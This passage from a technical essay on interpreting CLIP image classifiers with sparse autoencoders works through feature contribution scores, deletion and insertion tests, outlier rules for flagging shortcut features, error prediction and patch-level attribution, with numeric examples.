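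The part before the brackets is the feature's size, the length of its vector relative to that of the whole embedding. It grows with the activation and also depends on the projection, which shortens some directions more than others.

The first term in the brackets measures how well the feature matches the text. It equals the score of an imaginary image whose embedding consists only of this feature. This is the Logit Lens, a technique from language-model research that compares an internal direction directly with an output. It gives a feature the same value in every image.

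The last term corrects for the feature's similarity to the whole embedding. If a feature points in exactly the same direction as the embedding, removing a little of it shortens the embedding without turning it, so the score stays the same. In the formula, the feature's similarity to the text then equals the embedding's, so the two terms in the brackets cancel and the contribution is zero. If a feature is perpendicular to the embedding, the correction is zero and only the feature's similarity to the text remains in the brackets.

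### Two worked examples

Examples with only two features, whose directions are perpendicular and have length one, can show when the estimate works. These examples leave out LayerNorm, the SAE's bias and the error, so an embedding is a pair of activations.

Suppose feature 1 has an activation of 10 and feature 2 has an activation of 1, so the embedding is (10, 1), and the text embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The score is 6.8/√101, or about 0.677. Without feature 2, the embedding is (10, 0) and the score is 0.6, a loss of 0.077. To estimate this loss, we use the size of feature 2, which is 1/√101 or about 0.1, and its agreement with the text, which is 0.8. The correction is 0.677 × 0.1, or about 0.067. Subtracting the correction from the agreement and multiplying by the size gives 0.073, which is close to the true loss.

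Feature 1 is ten times larger and supplies 6 of the 6.8 in the dot product, but its contribution is negative. Removing it leaves (0, 1) and raises the score by 0.123, to 0.8, because feature 1 matches the text less closely (0.6) than the whole embedding does (0.677). A large feature can match the prompt quite well and still contribute negatively because it dilutes something that matches better. In a real diagnosis, it would be easy to mistake such a feature for evidence against the prompt.

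In the other example, the embedding is (3, 4) and the text embedding is (0.8, 0.6), which gives a score of 0.96. Removing feature 1 lowers the score to 0.6, and removing feature 2 lowers it to 0.8, so the true losses are 0.36 and 0.16. The estimates are +0.134 and −0.134, so the estimate for feature 2 has the wrong sign.

Gradually shrinking feature 2 shows why. As its activation falls from 4 to 2.25, the score rises from 0.96 to 1, because (3, 2.25) points in the same direction as the text. As the activation falls further to 0, the score drops to 0.8. The gradient gives only the slope at 4, where lowering the activation raises the score, and the estimate extends that slope all the way to 0.

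| | Embedding (10, 1): feature 1 | Embedding (10, 1): feature 2 | Embedding (3, 4): feature 1 | Embedding (3, 4): feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss when removed | −0.123 | 0.077 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Activation × gradient | −0.073 | 0.073 | 0.134 | −0.134 |
| Logit Lens | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Activation × Logit Lens, divided by the embedding's length | 0.597 | 0.080 | 0.480 | 0.480 |

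The estimate was accurate for the feature that made up a tenth of the embedding's length but inaccurate for the one that made up four fifths. A real image can have up to 64 active features, and the SAE's bias also accounts for part of the embedding, so most features probably make up a small share of its length. But the approximation is least reliable for the largest features, which are often the ones a researcher wants to examine.

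### Why contribution scores are not shares

In both examples, the two estimates are equal and opposite. This is true in general: the contribution scores of all the components add up to zero. If we double every activation, together with the SAE's bias and the error, the vector *z* becomes twice as long but keeps its direction. LayerNorm and the cosine ignore length, so the score doesn't change. The sum of the contribution scores is the estimated effect of changing all the components in proportion, so it must be zero. The formula gives the same result:

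$$\sum_j R_j = \frac{X \cdot t}{\|X\|\,\|t\|} - y\,\frac{X \cdot X}{\|X\|^2} = y - y = 0$$

Contribution scores therefore can't be shares of the score. Any positive contributions come with negative ones of the same total size, even when every feature in an image agrees with the text, as both features do in the embedding (3, 4). So adding up the positive ones can't show that lettering accounts for a third of the match with "garbage truck".

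In a real decomposition, the contributions of the named features alone usually don't add up to zero, because the sum also includes the SAE's bias and error. This is another reason to list the contributions of the bias and error alongside those of the features.

True losses don't add up to the score either. For the embedding (3, 4), they total 0.52, while the score is 0.96. The gap can be large when features overlap. Suppose two features have the same direction as the text and an activation of 5 each, and a third feature, perpendicular to them, also has an activation of 5. The score is 0.894. Removing either of the two matching features lowers it by only 0.187, but removing both lowers it by 0.894, to zero. If an SAE represents a logo with two similar features, removing just one will have a fairly small effect, so it is sensible to remove similar features together.

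### Explaining a choice between two prompts

CLIP classifies an image by comparing several scores, so the question is often why one prompt beat another. Suppose that an image of a fire engine scores higher for "garbage truck" than for "fire engine". The quantity to explain is then the lead of prompt A over prompt B, which is the difference between their scores. A feature's contribution to the lead is the difference between its contributions to the two scores:

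$$R_j(A \text{ over } B) = R_j(A) - R_j(B)$$

The rule holds for gradients because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. It also holds for the true drops in score when a feature is removed, because the difference between two scores falls by the difference between their drops.

A feature can raise a prompt's score and still work against the choice of that prompt, if it raises a competing prompt's score more. With the earlier embedding (3, 4), prompt A at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a second prompt B at (0, 1) scores 0.8, so A leads by 0.16. Removing feature 2 lowers A's score from 0.96 to 0.8 but lowers B's from 0.8 to 0, so A's lead grows to 0.8.

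The estimates for the lead are +0.42 for feature 1 and −0.42 for feature 2, compared with true effects of +0.56 and −0.64. This time both signs are correct. Subtracting the two formulas shows why differences tend to be safer:

$$R_j(A \text{ over } B) = a_j\,\frac{\|q_j\|}{\|X\|}\,\Big(\cos(q_j, t_A) - \cos(q_j, t_B) - (y_A - y_B)\cos(q_j, X)\Big)$$

The correction now depends on the size of the lead, and it disappears when the two prompts are tied. In a tie, the estimate always has the right sign, because removing the feature changes the difference between the two dot products by exactly the estimated amount, and the new length of the embedding only rescales the result. The gradient is therefore most reliable for close decisions.

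Dreyer and colleagues mostly explain the score for one prompt at a time. This makes sense for image search, where the score determines which pictures come first. For a wrong classification, the difference between the scores for two prompts is usually more informative, because it leaves out features that raise both scores equally.

### Logit Lens, activation times Logit Lens and Integrated Gradients

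The Logit Lens is a common alternative to activation times gradient. On its own, it leaves out the correction and how strongly the feature is active, so it can give a high value to a feature that is barely active or inactive in the image. This makes it unsuitable for explaining a single prediction, but it is useful for searching the dictionary for features that *could* raise a prompt's score.

Multiplying the Logit Lens by the activation accounts for most of the feature's size but still leaves out the correction. If we also multiply by the length of the projected direction and divide by the length of the embedding, we get the loss that would result if removing the feature didn't change the embedding's length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a post on language models, describes the same shortcut. Researchers often measure a component's direct effect using the normalisation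 from the original run, although actually removing the component would change the normalisation too.

Unlike contribution scores, these values add up to the score. For the embedding (3, 4), they are 0.48 and 0.48, which sum to 0.96. They can be used as each feature's share of the score, but they don't measure the effect of removing a feature. For example, in the embedding (10, 1), feature 1 has a share of 0.597, yet removing it raises the score.

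Integrated Gradients keeps the correction but replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating large SAEs, recommends it because the output may not change linearly with the activation, and the gradient at one point may even be zero when removing the feature would change the output.

The estimate for feature 2 in the embedding (3, 4), whose true loss is 0.16, depends heavily on where the gradient is taken. The gradient at the feature's actual activation gives −0.134, and the gradient at zero gives +0.8. The gradient halfway between them gives +0.051, which has the right sign but is too low. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses two versions of attribution patching, one with the gradient from each end. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken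 at the midpoint gave a close estimate near a model's output. Averaging over many points gives an estimate that approaches the true loss, if only this feature changes between them.

However, changing one feature at a time takes a lot of computation. Dreyer and colleagues use 10 steps and report that *N* steps take roughly *N* times as much computation as activation times gradient. This suggests that they change all the features together, because a separate path for each feature would take much more. A joint path wouldn't correct the sign in our example, because shrinking both features in proportion doesn't change the embedding's direction, and the gradient for feature 2 stays negative throughout. In a real embedding, the direction does change along the path if the SAE's bias and error stay fixed, so averaging the gradients may help. The average still doesn't measure the effect of removing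 a single feature.

### How large the errors are in practice

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of these estimates comes from language models, and it is discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for the connections between components. The estimates correlated weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large.

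Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In one model, the attention head with the seventh largest true effect ranked 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also found two types of failure in which attribution patching overlooks components that matter.

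These error rates probably don't apply to the last layer of CLIP. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and there is almost no network left after the last block. The post on LayerNorm also supports this, since removing LayerNorm from a language model did not make attribution patching more accurate, whereas normalisation is the only source of error in CLIP's last step. The results from language models are more relevant to earlier layers of CLIP, where the change has to pass through attention and MLPs.

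Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign. Their reliability score compares the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here δ is the change in the activation, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives and $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated effect. In one language model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

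In our example, the score for feature 2 in the embedding (3, 4) is only 0.18, too low to flag the wrong sign. Adding the second-order term changes the estimated loss from −0.134 to −0.110, which is still negative. Zhang and Wang recommend splitting large changes into several steps, and here two steps give an estimate with the right sign, 0.079. Their method is useful in deep networks, where actually removing a feature takes a lot of computation. After CLIP's last block, removing the feature directly is simpler. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) combines contribution scores with this kind of direct intervention in a web tool that lets users change the activations of the features it has identified.

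### The deletion and insertion tests

Dreyer and colleagues checked their contribution scores on ViT-L/14 with 100 ImageNet classes and 50 images per class. The prompt was always the name of the correct class. They compared six ways of ranking the active features: activation times gradient, activation times Logit Lens, the Logit Lens alone, activation alone, Integrated Gradients and random order.

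The deletion test sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero, one after another, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The test was run both with a separate ranking for each image and with one ranking per class, based on average contributions over the class's 50 images. The insertion test starts with all features at zero and restores them in order of rank, so a larger area is better.

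On deletion, rankings that combine activation with a gradient or with the Logit Lens scored about 17, better than activation alone (19 to 21.5), the Logit Lens alone (20.0), and random order (over 25). Using both the feature's size and its agreement with the text is clearly better than using only one. These tests provide much less support for the correction term, the main difference between activation times gradient and activation times Logit Lens.

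Dreyer and colleagues claim in their main text that activation times gradient consistently gave the largest drop on deletion and the fastest recovery on insertion. But in their appendix they describe activation times Logit Lens as comparable on deletion, and report that Integrated Gradients generally did best when many features were deleted. The deletion results therefore don't clearly favor one method.

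The insertion results are harder to explain. The Logit Lens scored 29.2, compared with 24.0 for activation times Logit Lens, 23.1 for Integrated Gradients and 10.0 for random order. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that agreement with the text and interactions between features matter more than activation in the early steps, and that gradients capture these interactions. This may be true of activation times gradient, but Integrated Gradients also uses gradients and did worse than the much simpler Logit Lens.

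A likely reason is that the gradient describes small changes to the complete embedding, whereas insertion starts with only the SAE's bias and error. From there, adding features that point towards the text embedding raises the score fastest. A few such features can score higher than the complete image. In the embedding (10, 1), for example, feature 2 scores 0.8 on its own but only 0.677 together with feature 1. A diagnosis usually concerns how a cue affected the prediction CLIP actually made, so deletion is the more relevant test.

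In the tests on ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, ranking features by activation gave odd results at the first step. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that some highly active features contribute nothing to the score or even lower it. A list of the most active features therefore can't replace contribution scores.

### Which images to average over

Finding which features matter for a class requires averaging over images, and the choice of images strongly affects the results. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged over 500 random images instead of images of the class, the Logit Lens performed best on deletion, and all the methods that depend on the choice of images did much worse.

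A feature for garbage trucks has an activation of zero in nearly every random picture, so its average contribution to "garbage truck" is close to zero, and common features such as sky or grass rank higher. The Logit Lens avoids this problem because it doesn't use activations. Someone who has a prompt but no matching images would do better to start with the Logit Lens and compute contributions later.

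It is better to compute a feature's contribution in each image and then take the average than to multiply its average activation by its average gradient. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the average estimated effect of removing a feature equals the product of those two averages plus the covariance between activation and gradient. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, so it gives the wrong answer when a feature is mostly active in images where it has a strong effect.

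### What a test inside the same SAE leaves open

A contribution score estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero, and the deletion test measures nearly the same thing by setting the top-ranked features to zero. A good result shows that the estimates are accurate enough to rank features, and that the ranking still works when several are removed together. It is no evidence that a feature has the right name or corresponds to anything a person would recognise, since a dictionary of meaningless directions could also pass. The test also can't reveal that a cue is missing from the features, because a cue hidden in the error term is never deleted.

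A ranking by true losses would have been the most informative comparison, and it takes little compute at this layer. It would have shown how much accuracy is lost by using the gradient. Dreyer and colleagues also tested only the first 100 classes of ImageNet, which in the usual order are all animals, so the test included no vehicles, tools or packaged goods, where logos and lettering are most common. The standard errors they report are tiny (0.01), but reflect only the variation between subsets of the same images, not how results would vary with other classes or a newly trained SAE. The evaluation may also be hard to repeat, since they mark that part of their public code as work in progress.

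Removing a feature can be misleading even when its effect is calculated exactly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens in activation patching. A direction can combine two parts, one that varies with the property of interest but doesn't affect the output, and another that can affect the output but normally has nothing to do with the property. Changing the activation along this direction then affects the output, which makes the property appear to be the cause.

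The same problem could occur at the end of CLIP's image encoder. In ViT-L/14, the projection reduces the 1,024 numbers of the class token to 768, so at least 256 independent directions have no influence on any score. But the SAE learned to rebuild all 1,024 numbers. Suppose one of its features detects lettering mainly from a discarded direction, but the feature's direction $v_j$ also has a small part that the projection keeps. The error term can cancel this part, so the lettering has no effect on the score. If we then subtract $a_j v_j$, nothing cancels the error term and the score changes.

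A contribution from a lettering feature would look like a shortcut even if CLIP never used the lettering. A large contribution of the opposite sign from the SAE's reconstruction error would be a reason to suspect this. Editing the lettering out of the photograph and checking whether the score changes is a more convincing test, because it doesn't involve the SAE.

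## Flagging features that should not have mattered

Contribution scores show which features raised a prediction's score, but not whether they should have. A person has to judge that, which is a lot of work when ImageNet alone has 1,000 classes and each image has up to 64 active features. Dreyer and colleagues propose two rules that narrow the search by comparing each feature with an expectation. The alignment rule bases the expectation on a list of words, and the outlier rule bases it on images of the class.

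### The alignment rule

The alignment rule flags a feature that contributes a lot to a prediction but doesn't match any expected label:

$$R_j(x, t) \geq \tau_{\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_j(t') \leq \tau_{\text{align}} \ \text{ for every expected label } t'$$

Here $R_j$ is the feature's contribution score and $s_j$ its alignment score. The user chooses both thresholds and the list of labels.

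When Dreyer and colleagues applied this rule to ViT-L/14, they used each feature's activation instead of its contribution, reasoning that activation does not depend on any particular prompt and that a strongly active feature could affect the scores of many prompts. They kept the features whose activation averaged more than 3.0 over the 20 images that activate them most, then searched these for features that matched the ImageNet-21k class names poorly.

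Since strong activation doesn't guarantee an effect on any particular score, this is a survey of the dictionary rather than a diagnosis.

The results also depend heavily on the list of labels. A list as long as ImageNet-21k mainly exposes features that don't represent objects, but many shortcuts are objects. In the photographs of coho salmon described earlier, the suspicious cue was the person holding the fish, and a feature for people would probably match some name in such a long list and so not be flagged. A short list written for the class, such as "fish", "fins" and "scales", would expose that feature, but it would also produce false alarms for every legitimate feature the user forgot to include.

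### The outlier rule

The outlier rule doesn't use names. It looks at how much a feature usually contributes in images of the class, and flags the feature when it contributes far more than that in a new image. If $\mu_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's contributions in the class's own images, the z-score of a new contribution is

$$z = \frac{R_j(x_{\text{new}}, t) - \mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j}$$

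Dreyer and colleagues flag z-scores above 3. They ran the rule on a ViT-B/16 model as follows:

1. Take every fifth image of the ImageNet training set, which gives about 200 images per class.
2. For each class, use the full class label as the prompt, and compute the mean and standard deviation of every feature's contribution in the class's own images.
3. Find images of *other* classes that score highly for this prompt. The cutoff is the mean score of the class's own images minus 1.5 standard deviations.
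4. Compute contributions in these images, and flag features with a z-score above 3 and at least 10 non-zero activations.
5. Review the flagged features by hand.

The cutoff in the third step is low. If the scores of a class's own images are roughly normally distributed, about 93% of them lie above it. A flag means that someone searching for the class would find an image from another class among the real examples. CLIP may still have classified that image correctly, because an image can pass the cutoff for one class while scoring higher for its own class name.

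Here is an invented example. The class is the bird, the prompt is "crane", and the 200 bird photographs have a mean score of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The cutoff is therefore 0.22, and a photograph of a building site passes with a score of 0.24. One of its active features responds to construction machinery. This feature is active in only 8 of the 200 bird photographs, perhaps because there is a harbour in the background, and contributes 0.010 in each of them. Its mean contribution is 0.0004 and its standard deviation is about 0.00196. In the photograph of the building site it contributes 0.030, so

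$$z = \frac{0.030 - 0.0004}{0.00196} \approx 15.1$$

The rule flags the feature, and a reviewer who looks at the images will quickly see that the prompt has two meanings.

But one of the eight bird photographs with a harbour has a contribution of 0.010, which the same formula converts to a z-score of 4.9, also well above 3. Nothing is wrong with this photograph, and it was one of the images used to define what is normal for the class.

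### Why three standard deviations is a weak threshold

The threshold of 3 comes from the normal distribution. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), the handbook that Dreyer and colleagues cite for the z-score, gives the probability of a normal value at least 3 standard deviations above the mean as 0.00135. With 64 active features, we would expect 64 × 0.00135, or about 0.09, chance flags per image, and more than 800 across 10,000 high-scoring images. Iglewicz and Hoaglin likewise warn that the largest of 100 normal values has a 12.6% probability of being at least 3 standard deviations above the mean.

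The real number of chance flags is probably much higher, because contributions are not normally distributed. A typical feature contributes zero in most images of a class and a substantial amount in a few. Even the non-zero activations may not form a bell curve, since *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that, in language models, the distributions of these activations often have several peaks.

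Dreyer and colleagues state that their rule assumes approximately normal contributions, or enough images for the central limit theorem to hold. But the central limit theorem is about averages: it implies that the *mean* of 200 contributions is roughly normally distributed around the true mean, with an error of about 7% of a standard deviation. The rule tests a single contribution in a single image, and collecting more images does not make the distribution of single contributions any less skewed.

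A simplified feature shows what the z-score measures instead. Suppose that a feature is active in a share *p* of the class's images and always contributes the same positive amount *r*. Its mean contribution is *pr*, and its standard deviation is $r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When the feature is active in a new image and contributes its usual amount, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{r - pr}{r\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

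The size of the contribution cancels out of the z-score, which exceeds 3 whenever the feature is active in less than a tenth of the class's images, even if its contribution is tiny.

| Share of the class's images in which the feature is active | z-score when it contributes its usual amount | Contribution needed for a flag, as a multiple of the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 4% | 4.9 | 0.6 |
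| 10% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

So for sparse features, the outlier rule mostly detects how rare a feature is within the class. The 10% row is also the worst case for a single feature, because at most one value in ten can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean in any distribution. In a normal distribution, one in 740 does. If 20 of an image's 64 active features were this rare in its class, and half contributed positively, an ordinary image would receive about ten flags.

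More basically, a high z-score is not necessarily a sign of error. The rule tests images from other classes, so we already know that they differ from the class. A photograph of a building site should contain things that photographs of birds lack. A heron may also score highly for "crane" simply because the two birds look alike, and a feature specific to herons could then get a very high z-score. A high z-score and a positive contribution make a feature worth inspecting, but neither shows that the cue is a bad one.

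The method therefore relies heavily on the human reviewers. Dreyer and colleagues report more than 220 failure cases after review, but not how many flags the reviewers rejected, so the rule's false alarm rate is unknown. Requiring a minimum contribution, as the alignment rule does, would be an easy improvement because it would remove features that are rare in the class but barely affect the score.

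### Other ways to limit false discoveries

Iglewicz and Hoaglin call z-scores "not satisfactory for outlier labeling", mainly because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. In a sample of ten, for example, no value can have a z-score above 2.85. This problem applies only partly here. The image under test is not in the reference sample, so it cannot inflate the standard deviation, but a few odd images among the 200 could still do so and hide a real problem.

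They recommend a version based on medians, with a threshold of 3.5:

$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(R - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the reference values from their median. The formula doesn't work for most SAE features. If a feature is inactive in more than half of the class's images, its median and MAD are both zero, so the formula divides by zero.

A simpler option is to flag a contribution only if it exceeds the feature's contribution in all 200 reference images. For any given feature, this would happen by chance in at most one of 201 images from the class, however the contributions are distributed. In the crane example, the building site would still be flagged, but another bird photograph with the usual contribution of 0.010 would not. Some chance flags would remain, especially for features so rare that none of the 200 images contains them. Using more reference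 images would reduce these flags, though it would not help the z-score, and the full training set has about 1,300 images per class.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a more formal control for SAEs in language models. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are not really associated with the outcome. The method gives every feature a knockoff, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the outcome. A classifier then receives the features and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

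$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight for the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight for the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with a score below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have a score above *t*. The method picks the lowest threshold *t* at which this estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of features selected.

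Enkhbayar tested this on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE with 32,768 features from the small language model Pythia-70M. Of the 512 features with the highest average activation, the method selected 129 as associated with positive or negative sentiment. A feature can miss a strict threshold and still carry some signal, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

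The method would need changes before it could help with CLIP. Its guarantee depends on knowing how the activations are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximates them with a normal distribution, the same assumption that causes problems for the z-score. Keeping only the most active features would also discard rare ones, such as a feature for a particular watermark.

Knockoffs also test association rather than effect, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what removing a feature would do. Gradients predict this much better. In four pairs of language model and SAE, when removing a single feature had an effect, they correctly predicted its direction 91% to 97% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep measuring effect with contribution scores and use statistical control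 to decide which unusual scores deserve attention.

An association can also be real but due to something else in the data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examined an SAE with 1,024 features and rejected candidates when other variables explained their apparent link to a concept. A similar check for a flagged machinery feature would compare its contribution in images of building sites with and without a crane. If the contribution is equal, the feature probably responds to building sites rather than to the machine.

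### Shortcuts that become part of the norm

The outlier rule also systematically misses shortcuts that are common in photographs of the predicted class. Suppose a logo feature is active in 40% of the garbage-truck photographs and contributes 0.020 each time. Its mean contribution is 0.008 and its standard deviation is 0.0098. If the feature also contributes 0.020 to "garbage truck" in a picture of a fire engine, the z-score is only 1.2. The rule would not flag the feature unless it contributed at least 0.037, almost twice the usual amount.

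This gap is serious because a shortcut looks more normal the more reliably it accompanies the right answer. The rule suits ambiguous words better, because the misleading images then contain something that is almost never in images of the class. This fits the results of Dreyer and colleagues, since about two thirds of the failure cases they list involve ambiguous words or compound nouns.

The rule can find a shortcut only if the dataset includes images that have the cue, belong to another class and still score highly. It also can't find cues that wrongly *lower* a score, because it covers only high-scoring images and high contributions. For instance, if CLIP fails to recognise garbage trucks in night-time images, the analysis leaves those images out.

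The alignment rule can flag some of what the other rule misses, since logos often have no good match in a list of object names. But neither rule is likely to flag a common cue that is also named in the list, such as the people in the salmon photographs.

### Predicting errors from features

A different approach is to use CLIP's known mistakes to learn which patterns of features go with errors. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) train a predictor to estimate from SAE activations whether CLIP has classified an image correctly. Their SAE has 49,152 features and takes its input from the second-to-last layer of the image encoder. They average each feature's activation over all the tokens and pass the 300 largest averages to a small neural network, which labels CLIP's prediction as correct, an error on an ordinary image, an error on a corrupted image, or an error caused by an attack.

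To get enough errors, Ma and colleagues collected images that CLIP misclassified in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. They also corrupted images with noise, blur, spatter or altered colour saturation, and attacked images with pixel changes or patches designed to mislead CLIP. They labelled every image that CLIP still classified correctly as "correct", even if it was corrupted or attacked.

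During training, the SAE first learns to reconstruct CLIP's tokens, then the predictor learns from the fixed SAE, and finally both train together. This last stage changes the SAE's features to make them more useful for predicting errors.

Ma and colleagues measure success by AUROC, which here is the probability that the predictor ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct prediction. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16. The strongest competing method there, SuperMentor, works from the raw image.

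| Dataset | FailSAE | SuperMentor | FailSAE without joint training | CLIP's token embeddings without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 91.7% | 82.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | 81.4% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 64.6% |

Without joint training, FailSAE does worse than SuperMentor on all three datasets. An ordinary SAE therefore isn't enough for good predictions, although part of the difference joint training makes may come from the additional images it uses. The ImageNet results are also modest in practical terms. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was 64.6%. The AUROC for the larger ViT-L/14 was only 70.9%.

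Ma and colleagues then looked at which features are active when CLIP fails. They took the 1,000 most often active features in each group of images and divided them into class-specific features, whose top images come mostly from a few classes, and ambiguous or style-related ones. For correct predictions, 703 of the 1,000 were class-specific, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images, 616 for corrupted images and 627 for attacked images.

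This account of failure is plausible, but it doesn't explain any single prediction. Blurring a photograph weakens the evidence for its class and adds a new style, so we would expect this shift whether or not the style features affect CLIP's answer. Class-specific features can also be spurious. A logo that appears almost only on garbage trucks would count as class-specific, so greater reliance on it would look like a sign that CLIP is working well.

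Ma and colleagues also tried to correct errors as they occur. For patch attacks, they slide a mask across the image until the predictor's confidence that CLIP is correct exceeds 0.85, then let CLIP classify the masked image. This recovered 81.2% of the failures caused by patch attacks on ImageNet. The result is useful, but the method changes the image and doesn't intervene on any feature.

Their other method sets the features associated with the wrongly predicted class to zero and repeats this until the predictor accepts the answer. They illustrate it with one image of a truck that CLIP labelled "automobile", and give no success rate. One example is weak evidence, because removing the features for "automobile" should make almost any automobile prediction switch to the runner-up. A proper test would also count how many correct predictions the method makes wrong.

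The main limitation for finding shortcuts is that failure is defined as a wrong answer. If CLIP recognises a garbage truck only by its logo, the answer is still right, so the image enters the training data as "correct". The predictor may even learn to treat the logo as a sign that CLIP can be trusted. To find such a case, someone has to examine the largest feature contributions in images that CLIP classifies *correctly* and judge whether each feature is good evidence. Dreyer and colleagues did this for skin lesions and found that a feature for reddish colouring was among the most influential for the non-melanoma class.

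## Tracing a feature back to image patches and earlier layers

Suppose we diagnose CLIP's prediction for a photograph of a garbage truck and flag a feature for lettering. The feature belongs to the class token, which represents the whole image, so its activation is a single number without a location. The lettering could be a company name on the truck, which is arguably fair evidence, or a logo pasted into the corner, which is not.

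Dreyer and colleagues analyze only the class token after the last transformer block "for clarity", and note that their analysis would work at any layer. This restriction hides where in the image a feature comes from and which simpler cues it was built from. By the last layer, CLIP has combined many of these cues, so one feature can represent a whole object and already include a shortcut.

### Where a feature is active

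The simplest way to locate features in an image is to run an SAE on the patch tokens too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 features and takes all 196 patch tokens and the class token from the 11th of the 12 layers, so each patch has its own list of activations. Multiplying each image patch by a feature's activation on that patch gives a map in which only the patches with strong activation stay visible.

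Unlike an ordinary heatmap, PatchSAE gives a separate map for each feature. For two photographs of hens in different settings, one feature was active on the hen in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one.

Lim and colleagues rank features for a whole image by counting the patches in which each one is active. This can miss small shortcuts, because a watermark may cover only three of 196 patches, and its feature will then rank far below those for sky or grass. Ranking features by their highest activation in any patch would be better for finding watermarks.

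The choice of the 11th layer matters because the score depends only on the final class token. Patch tokens after the 11th layer can still affect the score, since the class token takes information from them in the last block. A map made from the patch tokens after the 12th layer may look convincing but show something that CLIP never used.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether these features affect classification. When they replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. With every feature switched off, it was 0.1%, the same as guessing. Removing the features most often active in a class's images lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones. However, the replacement included the class token, which had already collected information from the patches in earlier layers. The test therefore shows that the last block depends on these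 features, but doesn't establish that it depends on them in the patches.

### Why an active patch may not be the cause

By the 11th layer, a patch token also contains information from other patches. In an invented example with two patches, patch B contains lettering, with a strength of 1, and patch A is empty. An attention head copies lettering information from B, adding 2.7 to A's token and 0.9 to B's. The lettering feature then has an activation of 2.7 in A and 1.9 in B. A map of the feature's activations therefore peaks at A, although blanking out A would remove no lettering.

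Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, look for the patches that cause a feature to activate, which they call the feature's effective receptive field. They take the feature's activation at one token and distribute it backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to all the image patches. They do this with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention.

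In one photograph, a feature labeled "Despair" activated most strongly on a patch of floor in the background, but attribution traced it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Someone diagnosing the model from the activation map alone would have suspected a background shortcut that doesn't exist. Another feature seemed to represent an open mouth, but attribution showed that it also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better name.

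Han and colleagues tested the method on CLIP ViT-L/14, with a separate SAE for each layer, trained on 500 million ImageNet patches. Their insertion test starts with a blank image, adds the original patches in order of rank and records how quickly the feature's activation returns. Across the layers, ranking patches by attribution restored the activation faster than ranking them by activation, and AttnLRP did better than plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. Attribution gave a modest gain even for features whose activation maps were already in the right place.

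This is good evidence that the top-ranked patches are *sufficient* to activate a feature, although a few patches on a blank canvas look unlike anything CLIP was trained on. It doesn't show that the patches are necessary. Han and colleagues state that the "Despair" feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Covering only the pills, then only the face, in the full photograph would test this directly.

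They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for mismatches between the most active patches and the patches that caused the activation. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and peaked at layer 22, near the end of the network, where about 14% of the inspected features had one. The rate in the whole dictionary could be quite different, because these 100 features aren't a random sample. In the Matryoshka SAEs used here, the first features must be able to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to be more general.

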